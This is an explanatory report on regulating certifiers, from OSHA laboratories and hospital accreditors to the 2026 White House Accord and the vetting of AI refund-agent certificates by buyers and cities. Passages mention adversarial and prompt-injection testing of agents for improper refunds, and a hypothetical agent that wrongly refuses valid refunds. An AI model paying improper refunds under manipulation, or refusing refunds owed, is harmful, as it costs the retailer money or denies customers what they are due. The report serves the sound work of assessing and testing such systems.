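The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator, requires employers to use certified versions of some products, including many kinds of electrical equipment. It leaves the testing to private companies that it recognises as "nationally recognized testing laboratories". The rules are in *Definition and requirements for a nationally recognized testing laboratory*, in the online code of federal regulations (eCFR).

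A laboratory applies to OSHA for recognition for particular products and must prove that it qualifies. OSHA can inspect its premises before publishing a preliminary finding. Anyone can read the application and has at least 30 days to object. Recognition lasts five years, and the laboratory pays the full cost of OSHA's reviews and audits.

After certifying a product, the laboratory must inspect factories to see whether new units still meet the standard, and check in the field that companies use its mark properly. An AI certifier with similar duties would have to compare the refund agent the retailer is running with the one it tested.

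OSHA also controls which standards count. A laboratory normally has to use a current standard that users, consumers, experts and public authorities had a chance to influence. It can propose a different one, but OSHA must first decide whether that standard is safe enough. When a publisher withdraws a standard, OSHA stops recognising it. A laboratory that revises its own standard must certify that the new version is at least as effective and send OSHA the supporting data, and OSHA can then reject the change. AIUC's quarterly revisions could fit a rule like this, because the laboratory notifies OSHA of a change instead of applying for permission.

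OSHA has revoked the recognition of Applied Research Laboratories. ISHN's *OSHA revokes ARL's status as a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory* (2008) reports that OSHA found deficiencies in the company's testing and certification work. The company did not correct them adequately or ask for a hearing, and OSHA stopped accepting its new certifications from 28 January 2008. At a hearing, OSHA would have had to prove its case before a judge. The right to a hearing protects laboratories from arbitrary decisions, but it also lets a bad one keep certifying products until the case is decided.

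The rules do not require OSHA to retest products that a laboratory has certified, so OSHA can discover that a laboratory has poor procedures without learning how many unsafe products the laboratory approved.

### Notified bodies

Under the EU AI Act, each member state has an authority that designates and monitors notified bodies, often on the basis of accreditation. The other member states and the Commission have two weeks to object to a new body if it is accredited, and two months if it is not. The Commission publishes a list of the bodies and what each may assess.

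Notified bodies must tell one another when they refuse, suspend or withdraw a certificate, so a vendor that fails with one body can't easily hide this from the next. Private AI certifiers have no such duty. It would probably help buyers a lot, because a vendor's chance of passing at least once rises with each certifier it tries.

If a notified body falls short, its national authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation, and the Commission can step in if the authority does nothing. Certificates from a body that loses its designation can stay valid for nine months if the authorities see no risk in the system and another body takes responsibility for it. This helps protect honest providers from the consequences of their certifier's faults.

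The arrangement depends heavily on national authorities, which may be reluctant to punish a company that employs people in their own country. After the PIP breast implant scandal, the EU changed its medical device rules so that experts from the Commission and other member states help assess each notified body.

### The Joint Commission's missed deficiencies

Medicare, the American public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, pays only hospitals that meet its safety requirements. Most hospitals show that they do through a private accreditor, usually the Joint Commission, which accredited 82% of participating hospitals in 2002. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, uses an unusually direct check on accreditors, comparing their findings with those of state inspectors who visit a sample of accredited hospitals within 60 days of the accreditor's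 visit.

GAO's *Medicare* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, analysed these comparisons for 500 hospitals between 2000 and 2002. State inspectors found serious deficiencies in 157 of the hospitals, meaning that each failed at least one of Medicare's broad requirements, such as those on nursing or infection control. The Joint Commission had missed the problem in 123 of them, or 78%.

| Type of requirement | Serious deficiencies found by state inspectors | Missed by the Joint Commission |
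|---|---|---|
| Building and fire safety | 107 | 87 (81%) |
| Patient care | 134 | 80 (60%) |
| Total | 241 | 167 (69%) |

At one hospital in Alabama, for instance, several exits had no emergency lighting, and nobody had inspected the fire alarms and sprinklers every year as required. State agencies generally inspected fire safety separately, whereas the Joint Commission relied partly on hospitals' own assessments. That may explain why the commission did worst in this category.

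The Joint Commission called the findings misleading. Its president, Dennis O'Leary, told American Medical News (2004) that the hospitals had met 98% of Medicare's requirements. His figure was correct, since the 500 hospitals each had to meet 22 requirements and the 241 failures were about 2% of the 11,000 total. But those failures were spread across 31% of the hospitals. The 31% would matter more to a patient, since one failure can be enough to cause harm. An AI certifier could give a similarly favourable impression by reporting that the agents it certifies pass 98% of controls without saying how many agents fail at least one important control.

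Some of the Joint Commission's other objections are stronger. A hospital's condition could change between two visits, and state inspectors could interpret a requirement differently. CMS tried to allow for this by counting a miss only if the deficiency had probably existed during the first visit, and it discussed disputed cases with the Joint Commission. GAO also concentrated on problems the Joint Commission missed rather than problems that only the Joint Commission found.

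The state inspectors' own results varied widely. Inspectors in California, Illinois and Ohio found serious deficiencies in more than 45% of their inspections, while those in Florida and New York found them in fewer than 10% and those in Louisiana found none. Hospitals probably do not differ that much, so some states must have missed problems or judged more harshly than others. The sample was also not properly random, and GAO warns against applying its percentages to all accredited hospitals. Even so, 123 misses are too many for timing and interpretation alone to explain.

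### A measure that can hide misses

CMS summarised an accreditor's performance with a "rate of disparity":

rate of disparity = (hospitals where the state found serious deficiencies − hospitals where the accreditor found comparable ones) / hospitals in the sample

For the 500 hospitals, this gives (157 − 34) / 500, or about 25%. A rate of 20% or more would normally trigger a review of the accreditor.

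GAO shows that the rate depends on how good the hospitals are as well as how good the accreditor is. Suppose an accreditor finds only 30% of the hospitals with serious deficiencies. If 100 hospitals in a sample of 200 have such deficiencies, it finds 30 and misses 70, so its rate is 35%. If only 50 have them, it finds 15 and misses 35, so its rate is 17.5%, which is under the 20% threshold. An accreditor could miss every deficient hospital and still pass if there were only 14 in a sample of 79. An official said that the threshold reflected what CMS thought Congress would accept, not evidence about safety.

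A regulator of AI certifiers could avoid this problem by publishing how many certified agents it retested, how many had serious faults, and how many of those faults the certifier had missed. A small scheme would also need a minimum number of retests, not just a percentage. GAO recommended inspecting at least 5% of accredited hospitals each year, after CMS had cut the share to about 1%. But in a new AI scheme with 60 certified agents, 5% is only three. If 12 of the 60 had serious faults, there would be about a 50% chance that the sample included none of them.

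### What has changed since 2004

When GAO wrote its report, the Joint Commission's rate of disparity had been above the threshold in all three years, but CMS could only make recommendations. A 1965 law had written the Joint Commission's special status into Medicare, so only Congress could remove it. Two associations, one for hospitals and one for doctors, chose 14 of the 29 members of the Joint Commission's board.

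Congress ended the special status in 2008, as GAO records in its follow-up to the report. Accreditors must now apply to CMS for renewed approval at least every six years. The Joint Commission also planned to make all its hospital inspections unannounced from 2006, to give hospitals less chance to prepare.

These reforms did not solve the problem. In *2020 Report to Congress*, Plunkett says CMS continued to criticise accreditors for missing problems with fire safety, infection control and patients' rights. NCHR, a health research and advocacy group, cites more recent CMS figures showing disparity rates of 46% for hospitals and 57% for psychiatric hospitals. These are much higher than the 2000 to 2002 rate, but they don't prove that accreditors became worse, because the samples and how strict state inspectors were may have changed. NCHR also objects that accreditors sell consulting to the kinds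 of organisation they inspect, which resembles the concern about AIUC helping vendors to close gaps.

CMS has looked for a cheaper way to check accreditors. Advisory Board's *Inside CMS' new pilot to evaluate hospital accrediting organizations* (2018) reports the start of a trial in which government inspectors watched accreditors at work instead of repeating the inspection later. Health Facilities Management's *CMS to restart its validation redesign pilot for 2022* shows that CMS did not abandon the idea during the pandemic. Joint visits save hospitals a second inspection and remove arguments about what changed between visits. However, as with witness audits, inspectors may behave differently when watched. GAO had already seen this in nursing homes, where state inspectors seemed more attentive when federal inspectors were present. Joint visits are therefore better for finding out whether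 inspectors are competent than how they usually behave.

The results also take a long time to reach the public. CMS published its report for the 2022 financial year in September 2025, according to MLO's *A summary of the CMS report to congress* (2025). A hospital's fire exits may not change much in three years, but an AI agent covered by a report that old would no longer exist.

### The White House Accord

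American policy on auditing AI companies has none of these enforcement powers so far. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's term for AI. It applies to companies that train and deploy the most capable models. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes its four layers of control:

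1. The company monitors what its models can do, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" makes its own assessment of whether they work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

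The structure is sensible, because bad news can reach the board without going through the managers responsible for the problem. But the Accord creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law.

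The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI. The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire an external auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls must be in place by 31 January 2027. The promise about the board is weaker, because the White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says that each company "will aim to have" its committee meet by the end of January.

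A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They will also arrive a month before the minimum standards are due, and each company sets its own standards. Two auditors could therefore both report that their clients' controls work as intended, even if one client's controls were designed to cover much less than the other's.

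Another problem, Desai (2026) writes in *Schellman CEO*, is that the Accord does not define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how an auditor should handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree a scope that leaves out the biggest risks, and still keep its promise. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and outside review of the auditors' work.

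Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits, and the article discloses this. Schellman would probably benefit from rules that favour established, accredited firms. She also praises the joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC, and Schellman is an authorised AIUC-1 auditor. But the text of the Accord supports her criticism, and OSHA's rules show that a government can define independence in one sentence. The remedy is easier to dispute, because strict professional qualifications could exclude small groups of researchers who are better at attacking models than any accountancy firm. Desai accepts that both kinds of expertise are necessary and that expensive audits could shut out smaller developers.

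People outside the audit industry also have doubts about voluntary access. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluations will produce meaningful oversight. A company that invites evaluators can usually decide what they see, unless a law or contract gives the evaluators a right to see more.

### The British roadmap and Californian proposals

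The UK government has concentrated on the people who do the assessments. In its 2025 roadmap, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology considered three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance:

- Professional certification or registration would show that an individual assessor has the right skills and follows a code of ethics.
- Process certification would show that a particular method of testing or auditing is sound.
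- Accreditation would cover assurance companies, as it already does for many ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers.

The department chose to start with professional certification. Methods of testing AI are still changing quickly, so a certified process could soon be out of date, and accreditation needs an agreed standard to judge companies against. The department planned to set up a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to create an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

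This order makes sense for a young market because a skilled person can switch to a better method without waiting for a committee. But professional certification would not have prevented most of the failures in the previous sections. The engineers at Brumadinho calculated the right number but were under pressure to sign. A code of ethics might have helped them refuse, but only if breaking it had consequences. The roadmap's future is also less certain than it was in 2025, because the government's website now labels it a publication of the former Starmer government.

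California's legislators have considered giving private certifiers much more power. Senator Jerry McNerney's 2025 bill, SB 813, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Supporters call them independent verification organisations. Each would have had to submit a plan for assessing and reducing risks, and the attorney general could have revoked its designation if, for example, it lost its independence or its methods became obsolete.

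The original bill would also have let developers use a certificate as a defence when sued over injury or property damage. That would encourage companies to seek certification without forcing them to, and several competing certifiers might find better methods than one regulator would. But developers would choose their own certifier, and a lenient one would provide the same legal defence as a strict one. An injured person could then lose a claim because of an undeserved certificate. A state that offered this protection would therefore need to check certifiers at least as thoroughly as CMS checks hospital accreditors. A weaker form of protection would treat the certificate as evidence of reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut.

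### Powers that make recognition meaningful

A regulator that recognises AI certifiers needs enough power to find bad certificates and do something about them.

**A public registry** should list every recognised certifier and the exact scope of its recognition, along with each certificate's agent, model version, dates and current status. The retailer could then see that vendor B's certificate was suspended last week. The registry should also show refusals and withdrawals, perhaps after time for an appeal, because vendors can otherwise hide them.

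**Re-inspection** is the only one of these powers that directly measures what certifiers miss. The hospital results suggest that governments should choose agents for re-inspection at random, train inspectors to apply the requirements consistently and publish how many problems certifiers missed. In the Gujarat experiment, repeat measurements were part of a package of changes that sharply reduced false reports.

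**Incident reporting** helps a regulator choose what to inspect beyond its random sample. CMS can send state inspectors to an accredited hospital after a complaint, as well as to those it samples. If vendors had to report serious incidents along with their certificate numbers, a regulator could see when several agents with the same certifier had failed in the same way. The regulator should keep these targeted inspections separate from the random ones when it calculates how often a certifier misses faults, because agents with complaints are more likely to be faulty.

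Withdrawal of recognition has to be a realistic threat. In 2002, Medicare paid about $98 billion for inpatient care at hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission, roughly 90% of its spending on hospital care. Even with full legal authority, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, could hardly have stopped recognising the Joint Commission overnight. Probation, a narrower scope of recognition or a temporary ban on new certificates would be more credible threats. The regulator should also prevent any one AI certifier from becoming too large to replace.

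**Liability for false marks** should cover vendors that misuse a mark and certifiers that misdescribe their checks. OSHA prohibits the laboratories it recognises from misrepresenting the scope of that recognition. EU law requires member states to penalise improper use of the CE marking. The FTC relied on the general law against deceiving consumers in its case against TRUSTe. The settlement came to less than $200 for each annual check TRUSTe allegedly skipped, which may be less than the checks would have cost.

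The White House Accord includes none of these powers. Without a new law, the government could start to improve it by asking each company to publish its auditor's name, the scope of the audit and any other business it does with the auditor.

### Cost, small certifiers and weak standards

Certifiers usually pass the cost of supervision on to vendors. OSHA charges laboratories for staff time and travel, and can begin to revoke the recognition of a laboratory that doesn't pay for an audit. A team of five that specialises in attacking AI agents may not be able to afford fees that a large company can pay easily. A regulator could charge in proportion to a certifier's income, or recognise a small team for one task, such as testing for prompt injection.

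Closed lists hurt small certifiers more than fees do. Before 1988, OSHA's rules named Underwriters Laboratories and Factory Mutual as the approved laboratories for many products. A smaller competitor, MET, had to go to court before OSHA opened the market to any laboratory that met published criteria. A government that named AIUC-1 or any other scheme in its purchasing rules would risk repeating this mistake.

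Strict admission rules can also cause a shortage of certifiers. When the EU's new medical device regulation took effect in May 2021, only about 20 notified bodies had qualified under it. Manufacturers waited so long for certificates that the EU later gave many older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply. The stricter rules were a reasonable response to PIP, but they kept old certificates in use for longer than planned.

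If a government recognises a weak standard early, the mistake may be hard to correct. Once vendors have paid for certificates and buyers have written them into contracts, both have a reason to resist a stricter version. The 1965 law that protected the Joint Commission lasted 43 years, including four after GAO showed Congress the results. But a government that waits for a perfect standard leaves buyers to choose between certificates on their own, and it learns nothing about how well the certifiers work.

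A government could reduce both risks by recognising several AI certifiers for two years at a time, each for a narrow task, and retesting from scratch some of the agents they certify. Recognition would end automatically unless the results justified renewal. During this period, a certificate could count as evidence in public purchasing but would not protect a vendor from lawsuits. Certifiers might complain that two years is too short to recover their costs, and some would stay out. That seems acceptable if it keeps recognition from becoming another permanent privilege.

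## A procedure for comparing rival standards

Until governments recognise AI certifiers on terms like these, each buyer has to compare rival documents itself. It can save a lot of work by asking the cheap questions first and stopping when an answer is bad enough. Suppose a retailer receives ten offers and would need 40 hours to examine each one fully, or 400 hours in total. If the first two hours on each offer are enough to rule out six of them, the comparison takes only 172 hours:

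10 × 2 + 4 × 38 = 172

The best order for the questions depends on how long each takes to answer and how many offers it eliminates. Reading a scope statement might take 15 minutes and rule out 30% of offers, or 50 minutes for each offer eliminated. Rerunning a vendor's tests might take 24 hours and rule out 40%, or 60 hours for each offer eliminated. The retailer should therefore read the scope statements first, even though rerunning the tests would rule out more offers.

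### The eight questions

| Question | Document to request | Sufficient answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What exactly does the vendor claim, and about which system? | The certificate or declaration, with its scope statement and the version of the standard | It names the agent on offer, the model version, the tools and the permissions | A badge with no document behind it, or a company-level certificate presented as proof about a product |
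| 2. Who assessed it, and who paid? | The assessor's accreditation or licence, and a list of its other business with the vendor | Someone outside the vendor supervises the assessor, whose fee is the same for a pass or a fail | The assessor helped to build what it assessed |
| 3. Can the buyer read the full report? | The report, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary | It gives the methods, the results and every failure, including repaired ones | The vendor offers only a summary |
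| 4. Could an outsider reproduce the result? | Model files for a proof, test cases and logs for a test, or samples of evidence for an audit | An expert with no ties to the vendor could repeat at least part of the work | The vendor calls the method proprietary and lets nobody check any of it |
| 5. What did the assessment exclude? | The lists of exclusions, assumptions and risks tested | Other evidence covers any exclusion that affects the buyer's main worry | There is no list, or it excludes payments |
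| 6. What happens when the model changes? | The log of changes since the assessment, and the rule for retesting | Each important change has a date and a retest | The assessor doesn't know about a change |
| 7. Who is liable if the statement is false? | The vendor's contract, the assessor's terms and any insurance policy | The vendor accepts liability for at least the likely loss | Vendor and assessor both disclaim it |
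| 8. What losses or incidents have certified systems had? | Incident records from the vendor and the scheme owner, with the number of actions | They count incidents by a stated rule and give causes and repairs | The vendor reports none but has no way to detect them |

A deliberate false statement should end the review of the vendor. If a certificate covers a different agent, the retailer should set aside only that certificate, because the vendor may have other evidence. Most other bad answers leave gaps that a test or a contract term can fill. For question 4, the retailer should first check only whether someone could repeat the work, and leave the rerun until an offer has passed everything else.

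A public registry is a quick place to start on question 1. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Ada*, for example, shows an AIUC-1 entry for a company that sells customer service agents. The retailer would still need the scope statement. Intercom, which sells a competing agent, says its AIUC-1 testing covered more than a thousand "enterprise risk scenarios", but a buyer of a refund agent needs to know how many involved refunds.

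Vendors have little excuse for refusing question 3. Fin, Intercom's agent business, tells buyers to ask for the AIUC-1 report and not just the badge. The testing company UL Solutions promises an assessment report with each ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in its *AI Management System Certification Service Terms* (2026).

Question 5 can reveal a gap even in a thorough programme of tests. The AIUC-1 controls that Sigman lists include a quarterly test for additional high-risk outputs "as defined in the risk taxonomy". The retailer should ask for that taxonomy, a list of risk categories, and check whether it includes improper refunds.

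UL's terms also show why question 7 matters, because they limit UL's liability to the fees and expenses its client paid for the service. A vendor that paid $30,000 for its certificate could recover at most $30,000 from UL under these terms. The retailer has no contract with UL, so it would need some other legal basis to claim anything.

### One purchase, three offers

Suppose the retailer pays 200,000 refunds a year and wants an agent to pay refunds of up to $200 without human approval. It worries most about refunds that break its policy, then about refunding the same order twice. The details of the three offers below are invented.

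Vendor C follows a self-published protocol whose author used a model checker to look for double refunds and payments above the limit. The model is public, and an outside expert repeats the search in an afternoon, so C does very well on questions 3 and 4. It does badly on question 2 because nobody outside the company has compared C's product with the published model. The proof also does not cover how the language model decides which customers deserve a refund, which is the retailer's main worry.

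Vendor B has a private certificate that names its refund agent. Its report describes 5,000 adversarial trials, but only 400 involved refunds, and the agent could pay no more than $50 in any of them. Even if those 400 trials were independent and the agent passed all of them, they could not rule out a failure rate of 0.75%. B also replaced the underlying model in October, two months after the last test. The evidence therefore covers refunds, but only for an older version of the agent with a lower payment limit.

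Vendor A's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate comes from an accredited certifier and covers the development and operation of its customer service products. The audit report shows that a named manager reviews each agent before release and that the company investigates complaints. None of this shows whether the agent would refuse an improper refund. UL's terms make the same distinction by excluding certification of any product, application or output.

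| Vendor | Question its evidence answers | What to add before purchase | Quoted price | Cost of additions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Does the company manage its AI responsibly? | Adversarial tests of the agent with a $200 limit | $60,000 | $30,000 | $90,000 |
| B | How did an earlier version of this agent behave under attack? | A retest with the new model and a $200 limit, with more trials on refunds | $70,000 | $8,000 | $78,000 |
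| C | Does the design prevent double refunds and payments above the limit? | A comparison of the product with the model, adversarial tests, and a review of how C handles changes | $45,000 | $40,000 | $85,000 |

C has the lowest price, but B is cheapest once the retailer adds the cost of getting the missing evidence. The retailer could choose B on condition that the new version passes the retest. If B refused to share its report, the retailer might have to pay $30,000 for its own tests, which would make B the most expensive offer.

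*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* advises buyers to check whether a vendor with an AIUC-1 certificate also has one for ISO/IEC 42001. That check is sensible for an agent the retailer will use for years, but for this purchase, B's log of changes and incidents over the past year might show almost as much about its management at a much lower cost.

Whichever vendor it chooses, the retailer should make its own payment system reject a second refund for the same order and cap the total refunded each day. These controls would work even if the vendor's evidence were wrong. They would also reduce the value of C's proof, since the retailer would no longer depend on C's design to prevent double refunds.

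### When less evidence is enough

With a daily cap that the agent cannot change, the retailer can estimate the most it could lose in improper refunds before someone intervenes:

largest loss = daily cap × days until someone notices

If the daily cap is $500 and staff check the accounts every week, the largest loss is $3,500, so a $30,000 assessment would be a waste of money. The retailer could ask what the vendor claims and how it handles changes, then try the agent for a few weeks while staff review its decisions. Vendor C's own declaration might be enough for this.

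With a cap of $5,000, the largest loss rises to $35,000. If the retailer sees a one-in-four chance that vendor B's retest would prevent a loss of that size, the retest is worth about $8,750, slightly more than it costs. With a cap of $100,000 and only monthly checks, the loss could reach $3 million. The retailer should want a second, independent team to test the live system. But it should first start checking the accounts every day, which would cut the largest loss to $100,000.

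The formula does not cover customers whose refunds the agent wrongly refuses. If the agent refused 2% of 200,000 valid requests a year, 4,000 people would lose money that the retailer owed them, and the cap would never apply. Staff should therefore review a random sample of refusals.

AIUC took a similar position in its submission to the Financial Stability Board, even though it sells certificates. It argued that rules need not prescribe a particular certification framework if the conclusion is transparent, based on evidence, proportionate to the risk and suitably updated.

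### What procurers, insurers and regulators each need

Vendor B's change of model in October would matter to the retailer, an insurer and a regulator for different reasons.

The retailer has to decide whether to trust one agent with its own money. It should ask B for the date of the change, the new model's test results and a retest with the retailer's settings. It needs only enough data on B's competitors to choose between the offers, and it can refuse to buy if B does not answer.

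An insurer can accept some bad agents if its premiums cover the losses. It would ask how many of its other policyholders switched to the same model, how much money their agents handle and whether claims rose after earlier changes. It should request this information in the same format from every customer, including those without certificates. A detailed report on B's agent alone would help the insurer price one policy but give it little information about whether the agents covered by 200 policies could fail together.

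A regulator is responsible for people who have no contract with B or its insurer, such as customers wrongly refused refunds. It would direct many of its questions to the certifier, including when the certifier learned about the change, whether it suspended the certificate, and whether it treated other vendors that changed models the same way. The regulator would need access to the certifier's records and the power to retest agents. Its evidence also has to withstand a legal challenge, whereas the retailer can reject an offer because it has doubts.

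### Contract terms

The eight questions mostly concern the agent as it was before the purchase. The contract should oblige the vendor to keep the answers up to date:

- **Full report.** The vendor supplies each new assessment report within ten days, including failures and repairs. The retailer keeps it confidential but may show it to its insurer, its own auditor or a regulator.
- **Notice of lapse.** The vendor tells the retailer within two working days if a certificate expires, or if the issuer suspends, withdraws or narrows it. The retailer can then reduce the agent's refund limit to zero without breaking the contract.
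- **Retest on change.** The vendor gives 14 days' notice of any important change and keeps the old version running until the new one passes. For an urgent security repair, it can make the change immediately and retest within ten days.
- **Audit rights.** The retailer can inspect the agent's logs and test it through an ordinary customer account without warning.
- **Liability for false statements.** The vendor guarantees that its statements about certificates and tests are true, and pays the resulting losses up to an agreed amount if they are not.

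UL's terms are a good model for defining a material change. A client must notify UL before it deploys a material change to, among other things, its models, parameters, data, intended purpose or major outside suppliers. If it does not, the certificate becomes invalid and the client must stop using it. However, the terms do not require anyone to tell the client's customers, so a retailer without its own notification clause could keep relying on an invalid certificate.

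Banks have more experience with such clauses. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common rules for EU banks, issued guidelines on outsourcing in 2019. They let a bank use certificates and audit reports from its suppliers, but *Guidelines on outsourcing* (Rummel, 2019) advises banks to check the quality of the certification and not to rely solely on such reports over time. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that the bank remains responsible for the arrangement. It adds that the guidelines explicitly require contracts based on such evidence to let the bank ask for a wider scope, within reason, and keep the right to carry out its own audits of critical functions.

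The law has since changed for IT services. Mondaq's *Third party risk management* (2025) reports that the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act began to apply to them in January 2025, so a bank buying an AI agent should consult that act first. The two contract rights would still help the retailer. For example, if vendor B's certificate covered only refunds to payment cards, the retailer could ask B to add store credit to the next assessment.

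Suppliers may resist unlimited audits, partly because one customer's visit can disrupt service for other customers or expose their data. A source quoted by Computer Weekly said Amazon, Google and Microsoft would not accept unrestricted access. As an alternative, the EBA guidelines offered pooled audits, in which one team visits on behalf of several customers. The large cloud companies accepted this.

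A retailer spending $70,000 may not have enough bargaining power to get all these terms. It should probably prioritize notice of changes, because without it the retailer can't know when its evidence is out of date. It can set the daily cap without the vendor's agreement.

### Public buyers and equivalent labels

The retailer is a private company and can insist on a particular certificate. A city in the EU that wants an agent to refund parking fees has less freedom. Directive 2014/24/EU, the main EU law on public contracts, lets it require a specific label as proof that a product has environmental, social "or other characteristics". But the directive's *Article 43 Labels* sets five conditions:

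- The label's requirements concern only the product or service the city is buying.
- They rest on criteria that anyone can verify objectively and that do not discriminate.
- The label comes from an open process in which groups such as government bodies, consumers and manufacturers can take part.
- Any interested party can get access to the label.
- A third party sets the requirements, and the company applying for the label has no decisive influence over that party.

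If AIUC-1 counts as a label, the third condition is probably the hardest for it to meet, because a consortium of security leaders may not be open to consumer groups and public bodies. The city should ask AIUC who may take part. No single vendor is likely to have decisive influence over a consortium of more than 250 people.

ISO/IEC 42001 is less likely to meet the first condition because it covers how a whole organisation manages AI. Giosa (2026) notes the same problem with sustainability labels, because many of their criteria work best at the level of the organisation. If a label meets the other four conditions but also covers unrelated matters, the city cannot require the label itself, but it can copy the relevant parts into its specification, such as a rule that the supplier tests each new version of the agent before release.

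Article 44, in the directive's *Title II Rules on Public Contracts*, lets the city require test reports or certificates from a conformity assessment body, which here means one accredited under EU law. Certificates from an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certifier can qualify, but AIUC's apparently cannot unless AIUC obtains such accreditation. If the city names one certifier, it must also accept certificates from equivalent certifiers.

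Likewise, a city that requires a label must accept any other label with equivalent requirements. The directive does not explain how to judge equivalence, and Swedish courts have looked closely at the wording of each tender. ModUpp2030's *Equivalent Labels* describes several cases:

- In 2009 a court of appeal let Gothenburg accept a work safety system that no authorised third party had certified, because the tender had not required third-party certification.
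- In January 2025 a lower court in the same city rejected a supplier's alternative to ISO quality and environmental certificates. The tender had required approval by an accredited body, and the supplier had signed its own.
- In July 2025 a Stockholm court let the island region of Gotland accept Rainforest Alliance coffee as equivalent to Fairtrade. The tender had not mentioned features such as a minimum price for farmers.

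ModUpp2030 considers the coffee decision superficial and argues that naming a label should be enough. It represents Swedish label owners, including Fairtrade, which benefit when public buyers name their labels. Article 43 was indeed meant to spare buyers from copying out a label's rules, which can run to more than 40 pages. But AI certificates with similar names can cover completely different things, so a city would be wise to add a few sentences about what it needs. It could ask for independent adversarial tests of the offered version from the past 90 days, including attempts to obtain improper refunds, with the results disclosed in full. A bidder with only an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could not then present it as equivalent.

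These rules will apply for some time. The European Commission proposed a replacement on 9 September 2026, according to Jones Day's *Commission Proposes EU Public Procurement Act* (2026). Loyens & Loeff's *From three Directives to one Regulation* explains that the replacement would not apply until two years after entering into force, and Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it.

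### The burden on small suppliers

A vendor with ten employees could spend more time answering questions about its agent than improving it. If 30 buyers each sent a different questionnaire that took 12 hours to complete, one person would need 360 hours, or nine working weeks, to answer them all. Buyers could instead accept one file that answers the eight questions, and ask separately only about their own settings. They could also share the cost of a test. Ten buyers would each pay $3,000 for a $30,000 assessment, provided the vendor is allowed to show all of them the result.

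Buyers should relax their demands when the stakes are low, but not merely because the vendor is small. An AI agent from a two-person company can transfer as much money as one from a large company. But requiring an expensive certificate can protect established vendors from a better product, so buyers should be willing to accept other evidence that is equally strong.

Under public procurement law, Article 43 already obliges the city to consider other proof, such as a technical dossier, if a bidder could not get the required label or an equivalent in time for reasons beyond its control. The bidder must still show that its product meets the requirements. This could matter for AI agents, since Fin puts the usual time for AIUC-1 certification at four to ten weeks, which may be longer than the bidding period. ModUpp2030 suggests making the label a condition for performing the contract instead of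 a condition for bidding. A small vendor could then win the contract before paying for certification. The city would need a right to cancel if the vendor failed to get certified, and should not let the agent pay refunds before certification.

The Commission's proposal would also help by lowering the annual turnover that public buyers can require. According to Loyens & Loeff, the limit would be half the contract's estimated value, whereas the 2014 directive normally allows up to twice the value.

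The retailer could give vendor C a similar chance by initially capping its agent's refunds at $500 a day and having staff review each one. If the agent handled several thousand refunds without a serious mistake, the retailer could raise the cap in stages and commission adversarial tests before each large increase. C would earn money while it built up a record, without having to pay for a full assessment before its first sale.
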